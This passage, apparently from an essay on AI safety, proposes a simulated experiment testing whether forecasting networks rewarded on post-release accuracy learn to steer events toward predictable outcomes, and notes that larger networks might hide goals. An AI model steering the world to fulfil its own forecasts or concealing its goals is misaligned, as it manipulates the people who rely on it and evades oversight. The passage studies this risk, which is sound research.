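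Researchers could test the question more directly by building a simulated world in which forecasts influence events, as in the example of the counter that moves left or right. They would train some networks only on fixed records and reward others for how accurate their forecasts proved after release. If Bengio is right, the second group should learn to steer the counter toward predictable outcomes, while the first should show no consistent preference beyond what its data explain. If the first group also steered the counter, his main safeguard would be in doubt. Even if it did not, larger networks might behave differently, or have goals that they had no reason to reveal in the simulation.
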